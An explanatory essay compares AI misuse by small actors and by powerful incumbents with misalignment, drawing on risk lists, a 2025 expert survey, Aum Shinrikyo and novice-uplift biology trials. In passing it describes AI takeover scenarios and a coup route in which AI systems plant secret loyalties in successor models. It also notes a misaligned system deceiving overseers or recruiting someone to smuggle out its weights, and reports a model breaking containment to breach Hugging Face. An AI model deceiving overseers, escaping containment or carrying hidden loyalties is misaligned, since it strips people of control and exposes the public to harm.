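# AI misuse by small actors and by powerful incumbents, and how each compares with misalignment

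## Who the misuser is: small actors and powerful incumbents

An AI system can do harm because someone tells it to, which researchers call misuse, or because it pursues something nobody told it to, which they call misalignment. People who work on AI safety disagree about which deserves more attention, partly because "misuse" covers both a cult trying to make a poison and a president with an army of robots.

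Misuse, in the broad sense, is harm that people cause by deliberately directing an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. The paper's own definition is narrower because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. If the head of an AI company orders the company's own system to help overthrow a government, it is hard to say whose intent the order violates, so the paper's definition arguably excludes a case that the broad one includes.

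Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that neither its developer nor its user intended. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers pass human overseers' checks, even though the system has the information that they are wrong. If an AI agent burns out a power line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance, that is an honest error rather than misalignment or misuse.

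The worst outcome people fear from misalignment is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. For example, the systems might run a country's servers and weapons and ignore every order to shut down, with nobody able to enforce the order. For misuse, it is a power seizure, in which people take control of a state, or of the world, by illegitimate means. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a head of state who pushes for military AI systems to put his commands above the law, then uses them to stage a coup. Some writers call a power seizure a human takeover, because people end up in charge.

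The same event may involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues, for example, mention the possibility of a misaligned system recruiting a malicious person to smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and all that anyone needs to run it elsewhere).

### Access and aim

The facts about a misuser that matter most for what follows are what they already have and what they want. These vary independently. A small actor is a person or group with few resources and no official power, such as a lone attacker, a terrorist cell or a criminal gang. A powerful incumbent is a state, a company, or a senior insider of either, that already holds authority or privileged access to advanced AI. Either kind of misuser may want to destroy or to rule.

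| | Aim: destruction | Aim: seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| **Small actor** | The cult Aum Shinrikyo releases nerve gas in the Tokyo subway (1995) | An outside group attempts a coup, for instance by hacking into a state's military robots (hypothetical) |
| **Powerful incumbent** | A state runs a biological weapons program (at least 15 countries in the twentieth century) | The head of an AI laboratory directs its systems to take over a government (hypothetical) |

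Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in five train cars during the morning rush hour. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured; Ryall, in the *South China Morning Post*, gives 14 dead. Nine months earlier, the cult had killed 8 people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. Although AI played no part in the attacks, discussions of AI cite the case, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) opens its chapter on malicious use with it, because it is a documented instance of a private group that wanted to cause mass death and spent heavily trying to do so.

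The cult's failures are at least as instructive. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological weapons program, the most extensive non-state program yet uncovered, drawing on interviews with senior members by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his colleagues. The cult first tried to make botulinum toxin. It produced an estimated 450 metric tons of yellow liquid and sprayed large volumes of it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill. Mice given the liquid showed no toxic effects, and neither did a cult member who slipped into a fermenting tank and nearly drowned. The cult then made 10 to 20 tons of anthrax slurry, apparently from a harmless vaccine strain. The slurry may have killed some birds and pets.

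Bleek thinks the most plausible explanation for the failure is that the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium, but that it would probably have failed at a later step even if it had. Its members lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill in handling living organisms that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. He also warns against relying too heavily on one very strange case, and blames much of the failure on bungling that a later group might avoid.

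States have had fewer difficulties of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues count 15 countries known to have developed biological weapons programs in the twentieth century, among them the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Some programs may still be running. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), the US State Department assesses that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program and has had the capability since at least the 1960s. The Washington Times (2025) writes that the same State Department report describes China's military as using AI in biological and toxin research with potential military applications. These are one government's assessments of its rivals, but they suggest that the destructive incumbent belongs in the table as a current case as well as a historical one.

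The right-hand column has no AI cases yet. Davidson and colleagues sketch how the chief executive of an AI laboratory could stage a coup, by having the company's AI systems build a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve one person or group) into the next generation of systems, which pass it on in turn until some of them are running military equipment. A coup would be harder for an outside group. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, but an outside group starts with none and would have to take control of someone else's forces. Outsiders also can't expect to get easy access to a model good enough at hacking to take over a state's military robots. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect AI-enabled coups to come from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

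### Cases that fit badly

Even Aum Shinrikyo doesn't quite fit the category of small actor. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and millions of dollars for weapons. It was "small" in that it held no office and controlled no state institution, which is probably the part of the definition that matters. Its aim also changed, from winning power legally to bringing about the apocalypse. Bleek traces its turn to mass violence to the 1990 parliamentary election, in which it spent millions of dollars and won only a token number of votes.

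State weapons programs raise a similar doubt about aims. A government that stockpiles anthrax may want it as a threat or as insurance, and may never intend to release it. "Destruction" in that cell therefore describes the weapon's effect more reliably than its owner's aim.

The 2001 anthrax letters are harder to classify than either. In September and October, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. For years investigators could not tell whether the attack was the work of a state, the work of a terrorist organization or an isolated act, and the text of the letters ("Death to America") pointed towards Islamist extremists. The U.S. Department of Justice, in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's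 infectious disease institute, and that he acted alone. Genetic analysis had traced the spores to a flask that he had created and kept there. According to the department, his motive was to rescue the vaccine program to which he had given his career, which was failing before the attacks and revived after them.

The case never went to trial because Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the scientific methods used in the case, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents* include an official February 2011 response to that review.

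If the attribution is right, Ivins is hard to place in the table. Bleek counts the letters as a "non-state" effort, alongside Aum Shinrikyo's, and by motive that seems correct, since no government ordered or wanted the attack. But the strain, the laboratory and the specialized equipment all belonged to the state, and he had spent more than twenty years in a state job learning to use them. He sought neither destruction for its own sake nor political power.

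Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars and tons of slurry but, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody with biological weapons. One man with lab access and the right training killed five people with a few envelopes of powder, if the attribution holds. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that access and skill were scarce and money was not. This is why so much of the argument about small actors and AI is about whether a model can substitute for the missing expertise.

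A junior employee who steals an AI model may have access to the weights but no authority. The employee could run the stolen copy without the developer's monitoring, and perhaps with its safety training removed, but could not decide how the company trains its next model, set thousands of the company's machines to work, or tell the security team to ignore what is happening. A chief executive may be able to do all of these things. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting the number of people who can access model weights on their own, which makes sense as a protection against the junior employee but does less to stop a superior who can change the access rules.

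So "resources and access" covers things that an actor can have separately, and the thief is best thought of as a small actor with one of an incumbent's assets, the model. Selling the model to a foreign government would put it in the hands of an incumbent. Posting it online would make its weights open, meaning that its parameters would be public and anyone could run and alter it, and would give it to every small actor with enough hardware.

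### What a ranking has to settle first

Anyone who claims that one danger is the largest has to choose a misuser, a definition of catastrophe, and a time period. People often make these choices without saying so.

How the risk from small actors compares with the risk from powerful incumbents depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. The threshold could be a million deaths, human extinction, or lock-in, which is a political order so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Hendrycks and colleagues count both extinction and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes, meaning catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. Davidson and colleagues think that coup leaders with advanced AI might stay in power indefinitely, but that outsiders could prevent lock-in if the leaders held only one state.

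Some invented figures show how much hangs on this. Suppose that over twenty years there is a 5% chance that a small group uses AI to kill at least a million people, and a 0.1% chance that such an attack ends humanity. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an incumbent uses AI to seize power, that one seizure in four becomes permanent, and that none of them kills a million people. Then:

- by the million-death standard, small actors are the larger danger, at 5% against nothing;
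- by the standard of unrecoverable outcomes, incumbents are, at 0.5% against 0.1%;
- by the standard of extinction alone, small actors are again, at 0.1% against nothing.

The probabilities are the same throughout, so two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about which misuser is more dangerous.

The length of a forecast matters partly because risk accumulates. If a danger has a constant yearly probability *p*, the chance that it occurs at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*, so a 1% yearly risk comes to about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. Constant risk is a poor assumption for AI, however, because the systems keep changing. Davidson and colleagues say that the coups they describe need AI far more advanced than what existed in April 2025, when they wrote, and that some of the routes also need it installed in governments and armies. Help with a known pathogen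 presumably requires less advanced AI. Forecasters who look only two or three years ahead will therefore tend to rank terrorists as a greater danger than presidents, while those who look to the middle of the century have to take both seriously, along with AI takeover.

The claim that "misuse is a bigger risk than misalignment" means different things depending on who the misuser is. Someone thinking of Aum Shinrikyo probably means that, over the next several years, a small group is more likely to kill a great many people with AI's help than a misaligned system is to do so unprompted. Evidence of uplift would support this claim, where uplift is how much more likely someone is to succeed at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available. Someone thinking of a laboratory head or a president means that people at the top are more likely to use obedient AI to take lasting control than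 misaligned AI is to take control from everybody. Uplift to amateurs has almost no bearing on this second claim, which depends much more on whether machines can replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. A person who expects would-be mass killers to keep bungling their attacks even with AI's help, and armies to consist largely of robots soon, has good reason to reject the first claim and worry a great deal about the second.

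## How published risk lists and expert surveys sort the misusers

Most published lists of AI risks have a heading for misuse, but they differ on whether a president who uses AI to stay in office belongs there with terrorists or under another heading. This matters because researchers turn the lists into surveys and journalists report a percentage for each heading, so the meaning of a percentage for "misuse" depends on whom that heading includes.

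### Where the lists draw the line

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of misuser under the heading of malicious use. Their chapter begins with bioterrorism and goes on to governments and companies that use AI to concentrate power. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues adopted a narrower definition based on the developer's intent. It covers a hostile government that gets hold of a model, but arguably not the developer's own leaders. Whether it covers a friendly government that uses a model against its domestic opponents depends on what the developer wanted.

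Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power a category each in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, goes further and keeps the word "misuse" for destruction alone. Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) imagines a future in which AI has gone badly and sets out five ways it could have happened:

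- catastrophic misuse, meaning cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- misalignment and loss of control;
- concentration of power among a few people;
- a shift of world power towards authoritarian states;
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up and no single one is to blame.

Even Barak's list mixes different risks under its heading for power. The heading covers bad actors who use AI to turn a democracy authoritarian, which is a power seizure, but also an economy so unequal that its owners hold most of the political power. Those owners could become that rich without breaking a law or giving an AI system a harmful instruction.

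The broadest definition of misuse comes from Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk. It includes any existential risk from very powerful AI that arises from human decisions rather than from an AI system working against its operators, even if nobody intends the harm. A war that starts because two automated command systems misread each other would count.

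Martin then sorts the cases by how they end. If humanity dies out because of weapons used in an AI-driven war, the case counts as War. If somebody uses the weapons in any other setting, or if AI has merely made civilization too fragile to survive, it counts as Decay. If humanity survives under a permanent and plainly horrible social order, it counts as Totalitarianism. (A fourth category, for futures that look pleasant but fall far short of what was possible, is outside the report's scope.)

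Sorting by outcome puts different kinds of misusers in the same category. Decay includes terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons, but also AdvanTech, an imaginary company that crushes its competitors, manipulates the media and evades regulation. It also includes a hacker collective whose virus brings down banks and hospitals around the world. The hackers are a small actor backed by an incumbent, in this case a rogue state. Martin's overall rating for Decay therefore can't be read as a rating of small actors alone, or of companies that entrench themselves.

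The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used those categories to survey 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Three of the 24 come under "malicious actors and misuse": weapons and cyberattacks; disinformation, surveillance and influence; and fraud. Power centralization comes under socioeconomic and environmental harm, along with unemployment and the energy use of data centers. A total of the "misuse" categories would therefore leave out people who use AI to seize power, except where they use surveillance or disinformation.

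| List | Terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen | Leader who takes over a state with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misuse only if the developer did not intend it |
| Amodei | Misuse for destruction | Misuse for seizing power |
| Barak | Catastrophic misuse | Concentration of power |
| Martin | Decay | Totalitarianism, if it reaches most of humanity |
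| AI Risk Repository | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization |

The lists group terrorists with usurpers less often than one might expect, and only Hendrycks and colleagues do so without qualification. The lists are worse at separating terrorists from hostile states. Barak's discussion of cyberattacks covers individuals, organized criminals and governments. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their weapons category runs from national autonomous weapons programs to lone actors with off-the-shelf AI tools.

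Grouping small actors with governments hides an important difference, because a government with a weapons institute already has the laboratory skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Evidence that a chatbot can coach a novice through laboratory work should raise the estimated risk from the next cult a good deal, but the estimated risk from such a government much less.

### What the developers' own rules cover

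The large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Barak cites those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of policies on catastrophic misuse in his narrow sense. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for others.

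Neither list includes a seizure of power by the people who run the company. Part of the reason is probably that no test of a model can show whether the chief executive can be trusted with it, whereas a company can test whether the model helps with a pathogen, and that result holds whoever the user is. Executives also can't easily be expected to write and enforce a procedure for dealing with their own misconduct.

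The frameworks are therefore a poor guide to which misuser is more dangerous. The large amount of space they give to biological weapons shows that companies consider the threat serious, testable and something they can act on, but not that companies considered a coup and found it less likely.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, participants answer a survey anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then change their answers in the next round. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Most worked at universities or other research organizations, and nine came from frontier AI companies.

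Each expert chose the categories they knew about and rated only those. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios, a business-as-usual world in which governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks, and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

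The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. Three of them matter most for comparing misusers:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
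| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm by whichever harm reached the highest level. Awkwardly, this makes a wave of ransomware that costs $100 billion and kills nobody catastrophic, while an authoritarian takeover of a country is only severe. The takeover counts as catastrophic only if the expert thinks it amounts to lock-in or a total surveillance state. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

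At least one panelist seems to have been thinking of financial damage. In a comment on the severity of weapons and cyberattacks, this expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more than $20 billion of damage a year. Over five years, that would pass the $100 billion mark even without terrorism or a pathogen. Anyone who believes the figure, whether or not it is right, will give this category a high chance of catastrophe, mostly because of ordinary criminals.

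The table below shows the results for the categories related to misuse by small actors, misuse by powerful incumbents, and misalignment. The last column groups the categories by who does the harm.

| Category | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts | Who does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Lone attackers, criminals, terrorists, states |
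| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Companies, governments, the very rich, lawfully or not |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Any misuser, a misaligned system, or nobody on purpose |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 3.44 at most | About 17% | 9% | AI systems |

Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals at 9% with pragmatic efforts, a fall of 8 points, which implies about 17% without them. This risk was not among the top five for mean severity, where false information ranked fifth with 3.44.

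The panel appeared to rank both kinds of misuse above misalignment, but the statistics give reason to be cautious about relying on that ranking.

The 95% intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and for power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) both contain 17%. The ratings also come from partly different people, since 84 of the experts claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, 80 of power centralization, and 125 of AI pursuing its own goals. If specialists worry most about their own specialty, as Saeri and colleagues suspect they may, a gap of a few points between two categories could reflect which experts rated each one.

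The ranking also depends on the measure used. False information has a higher mean severity than misalignment, but its chance of catastrophe is 12.8%, several percentage points lower than misalignment's. A risk that will very probably do moderate harm can have a higher mean than one that will probably do little harm but might do enormous damage, even though the second is more likely to be catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe is therefore more relevant than the mean for readers concerned with catastrophe.

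One question let every expert compare all the categories by choosing up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Of the experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralization, 22.1% disinformation and influence, and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. AI pursuing its own goals was not among the five most popular choices. This is better evidence that the panel worried more about people than about misaligned systems, though only about a quarter of the experts chose the most popular category.

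### What cannot be separated

The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is not broken down by attacker, and a breakdown could change the ranking. Suppose the experts had states in mind for two-thirds of it and small actors for the rest. Small actors would then account for 7%, well below misalignment's 17%. If the proportions were reversed, they would account for 14%. Both splits fit the published numbers. Saeri and colleagues explain that they kept the category whole because the survey was already very long and a finer division would have asked too much of the experts.

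The definition of power centralization covers power and resources gathering in the hands of those who own or have access to powerful AI, and benefits being unfairly distributed. It does not require illegitimate means, so an expert who expects a handful of companies to become extremely rich, with no coup or rigged election, could reasonably rate it high. The 18% is therefore not the probability of a power seizure, and probably isn't close to it.

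"Dangerous capabilities" is the hardest of the four to sort. It covers systems whose skills in deception, weapons development, hacking or political strategy could cause mass harm, whether through malicious people, misaligned AI or plain failure. Saeri and colleagues place harm that requires a person to use the AI under weapons, and harm that could happen in any of these ways under dangerous capabilities, but they say an AI system that helps synthesize a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Adding the two categories' percentages would therefore count some disasters twice, and assigning the whole 21.5% to either misuse or misalignment would be wrong.

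Even the misalignment category is wider than its name suggests, because it includes systems that violate ethical standards as well as those that act against the goals of their designers or users. An expert who read this definition literally could have included a system that obediently carries out a dictator's orders. Other panelists doubted that the category described anything real. One wrote that AI tools are not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. An expert could therefore have given a low rating either because they shared this doubt or because they thought misaligned goals were likely but manageable.

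Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were, including developers, users and governance bodies, and how responsible each was for addressing the risks. They did not ask which actors would do the harm. For most risks, the panel gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments and regulators. For power centralization, these are also the actors most likely to cause the harm. One panelist made a similar point, calling power centralization a stubborn risk because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to gain from it.

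There is more reason to doubt the panel's probabilities than its ranking of the categories. The panelists are specialists without a forecasting track record, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used a far stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The threshold must explain some of the gap between their estimates and the panel's, though it is hard to say how much. If the panel overestimated every category by the same factor, the ranking would be the same.

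The answers are also nearly a year old. The panel finished in November 2025, eight months before an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions the breach in its report on the study. Some panelists who doubted that AI systems would do harm on their own initiative may rate the risk differently now.

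### Surveys that asked about scenarios separately

Two older surveys used finer categories. One, published by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett in 2021, asked researchers to give probabilities to five scenarios for an existential catastrophe from AI, with a further option for anything else. The first scenario was a takeover by a superintelligent system. Two more came from Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In one of these, AI systems chase measurable targets at the expense of what people want, and in the other they come to seek influence for themselves. The remaining two were AI-driven war and AI misuse.

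Martin, who used this survey as a starting point, reports that, going by the medians, war, misuse and "other" together received about 40% of the probability and "other" alone received 20%, which leaves around 20% for war and misuse combined. The respondents' median confidence in their own numbers was low, at 2 on a scale that went up to 7.

Separating war from other misuse helped, because it took at least some states out of the misuse category. The categories worked less well for people who seize power. Martin describes the survey's misuse category as one for destructive misuse, and he found scenarios of permanent, oppressive stability among the written answers under "other". He created a totalitarianism category for them. Some respondents were worried about people taking power and had to write that in themselves.

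The 2023 edition of the survey by AI Impacts, a research group, comes closest to addressing the right question. Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. One scenario was dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and another was authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. For each, 73% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

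The tie between the small actor and the incumbent is limited evidence, because respondents rated their concern rather than each scenario's probability, and they could be extremely concerned about every item on the list. A ruler who controls a population already has power, so that scenario describes how a regime might become permanent more than how someone might seize a state. Still, these researchers considered the small actor and the incumbent as separate items and did not rate either as clearly more concerning.

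### Who says that misuse comes first

Some published claims rank misuse first among AI risks, or seem to, but only some of them rest on evidence about the misuser they name.

Axios reported that experts see a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous capabilities with weapons or do harm that could cost millions of lives. This merges the survey's weapons category with its category for dangerous capabilities, which had almost the same score. It also describes "catastrophic" harm only in terms of deaths, when $100 billion of damage would have been enough. The sentence makes AI the subject and mentions no misuser, so a reader might take it as a warning about terrorists, armies or AI systems that have escaped human control. The survey offers some support for each reading.

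The university's summaries have a milder version of the same problem. MIT Sloan writes that advanced capabilities could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or by centralizing power, which puts every danger discussed here in one category. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the dangerous capabilities category with a panelist's remark that the potential for "catastrophic misuse" remains even with safety measures in place. That panelist evidently took the category to be about misuse. It is unclear how many of the other 119 panelists who claimed knowledge of it did the same.

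Martin calls war the biggest threat. The actors in his illustrative story are China and the United States, which enter an arms race in bioweapons, drone swarms and new nuclear arms before China invades Taiwan. He rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility. Totalitarianism gets moderate to high severity but low plausibility, and Decay gets high plausibility but moderate to low severity. He says the underlying scores come from intuition and an initial judgment.

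But Martin ranks only the dangers that come from human decisions. His report doesn't cover AI takeover, so "biggest" cannot mean bigger than misalignment, although he does remark that war has more precedent than a takeover by AI. His evidence is that new technologies have often proved destructive through war, and that some destabilizing AI weapons look feasible soon. This supports a conclusion about states fighting each other, but it gives no support to the idea that terrorists are the main danger and little to the idea that presidents are. The report's finding on small actors is a separate one, that bioweapons and cyberattacks are the most worrying weapons in the near term, partly because they are becoming easier to get.

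Barak, the clearest of these writers, says he is particularly concerned about power being concentrated in a small group of unelected humans, or in a government that no longer has to fear that its officials will resign or leak. He does not rule out a takeover by scheming AI, but he thinks it less likely than he once might have, because when current models fail, the failure is still related to the task they were given.

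He also uses evidence relevant to each risk. On bioweapons, he considers whether attackers lack information or materials, and how quickly open models are improving. On concentration of power, he points to laws that did not anticipate mass surveillance by AI, legislatures and courts that have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, and unequal access to computing power.

Barak's concern is not quite a forecast, because if things do go wrong, he would bet on the "hot mess", a combination of many failures with no single cause. A criminal gang, a careless company and an overreaching government might each contribute to that outcome, so a survey that made experts choose between them would have no right answer.

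## The case that small actors are the larger danger

Killing millions of people takes both the desire and the ability, and so far few people have had both. Those who rank small actors as the largest danger from AI think it will give the ability to people who already have the desire.

### Ability and motive

People who are able to cause mass deaths may be less likely to want to. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei takes this argument from an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote 25 years earlier. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. Anyone who could release a plague is likely to have a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers.

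Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation. Besides providing instructions, he worries, a model could coach a person of average ability through weeks or months of work and help find the fault whenever something failed, much as technical support helps people who know little about computers. This help would substitute for the expertise that Aum Shinrikyo lacked despite its millions.

The negative correlation between ability and motive is plausible, but probably weaker than the contrast between a loner and a virologist suggests. Bruce Ivins, if the investigators were right about him, had both. Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), also cites evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. If so, some people with the motive already have part of the ability, and an engineering graduate with a cause may be more worrying than a school shooter. In January 2026, Amodei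 estimated that models without safeguards were probably nearing the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, though not one in biology, produce a biological weapon from start to finish.

So many people use AI that some will want to cause mass harm, even if that motive is very rare, and an attacker has to succeed only once. Coaching someone through a procedure that experts already know also takes less capability from a model than taking over a country, so this danger should arrive first. It fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some technologies could make devastation almost inevitable unless societies govern themselves very differently.

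### An estimate of expected harm

The argument is easier to examine as a product of four quantities:

expected deaths per year = *N* × *t* × *s* × *H*

Here *N* is the number of people with access to a capable model, *t* is the share of them who try to cause mass death in a given year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the average number of deaths per successful attempt.

The term *s* is the chance of success among people who try. Trained virologists might have a good chance, but hardly any of them try, so their skill barely affects *s*. If Amodei is right about ability and motive, *s* has been low because most of the people who try lack the skill, and a tool that helped beginners would raise it a good deal.

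Suppose 200 million people have access, one in 100 million of them attempts an attack each year, and a successful attack kills a million people on average. That gives two attempts a year. In the table below, the multiplier of 1.42 comes from a laboratory trial, and every other number is invented.

| What AI does | Attempts per year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
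| Nothing | 2 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| Multiplies the chance of success by 1.42 | 2 | 0.142% | 2,840 |
| Multiplies the chance of success by 10 | 2 | 1% | 20,000 |
| Does the same, and twice as many people try | 4 | 1% | 40,000 |

AI mainly raises *s*. It can also raise *N* when prices fall or a developer publishes a model's weights, and *t* if people who would once have thought an attack hopeless decide to try. It raises *H* if it helps someone make a deadlier weapon or spread one more effectively.

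A single success could be a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one matters. Two attempts a year would make 20 in a decade. If each has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 2%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 18%.

The quantities are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in *t* changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in *s*. Researchers can get a rough idea of *s* by watching beginners work, but they have no comparable way to measure *t*.

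### Beginners in a laboratory

The most direct evidence about beginners comes from a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants came from the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in an equipped laboratory, without a written protocol or a teacher, on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless.

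Researchers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous biology. The other 76 could use only the internet, and firewalls blocked their access to AI tools.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance, but the trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

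Other results from the trial favor AI a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have more than doubled the chance of success, or it may have lowered it by about a quarter. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

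A modest uplift on each step could in principle compound over a long project, since five steps with an uplift of 1.42 each would give a combined uplift of nearly 6. But the same model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32. One reason may be that the AI systems often gave wrong answers about molecular cloning, the task of assembling pieces of DNA, and poor help with one required task limits the gain in completing all of them.

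The trial may understate what AI could do for an attacker now, because the models are more than a year old and the participants were not especially good at using them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. A terrorist would have to acquire the laboratory and materials in secret, choose something far more dangerous than a harmless virus, and find a way to release it.

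Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI. The barrier that Bleek saw in Aum Shinrikyo's case may therefore be high for some techniques and surprisingly low for others.

Computer-based tests show a much larger uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Beginners with AI often came close to human experts or beat them. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which the two groups did about equally well.

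The computer tests suggest that AI makes a beginner several times more capable, but the laboratory trial's best estimate is less than half that, with a wide margin of error. The laboratory result deserves more weight in estimating *s*, because an attacker has to produce a physical weapon. Amodei writes that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Doubling is within the trial's interval for a typical task, and tripling is just outside it.

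### Known weapons, novel weapons and well-resourced groups

Such measurements led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4, and its successors up to Opus 4.5, under stricter protections than it had used before. Anthropic was mainly concerned that a person with modest training might make a weapon that experts already know how to make.

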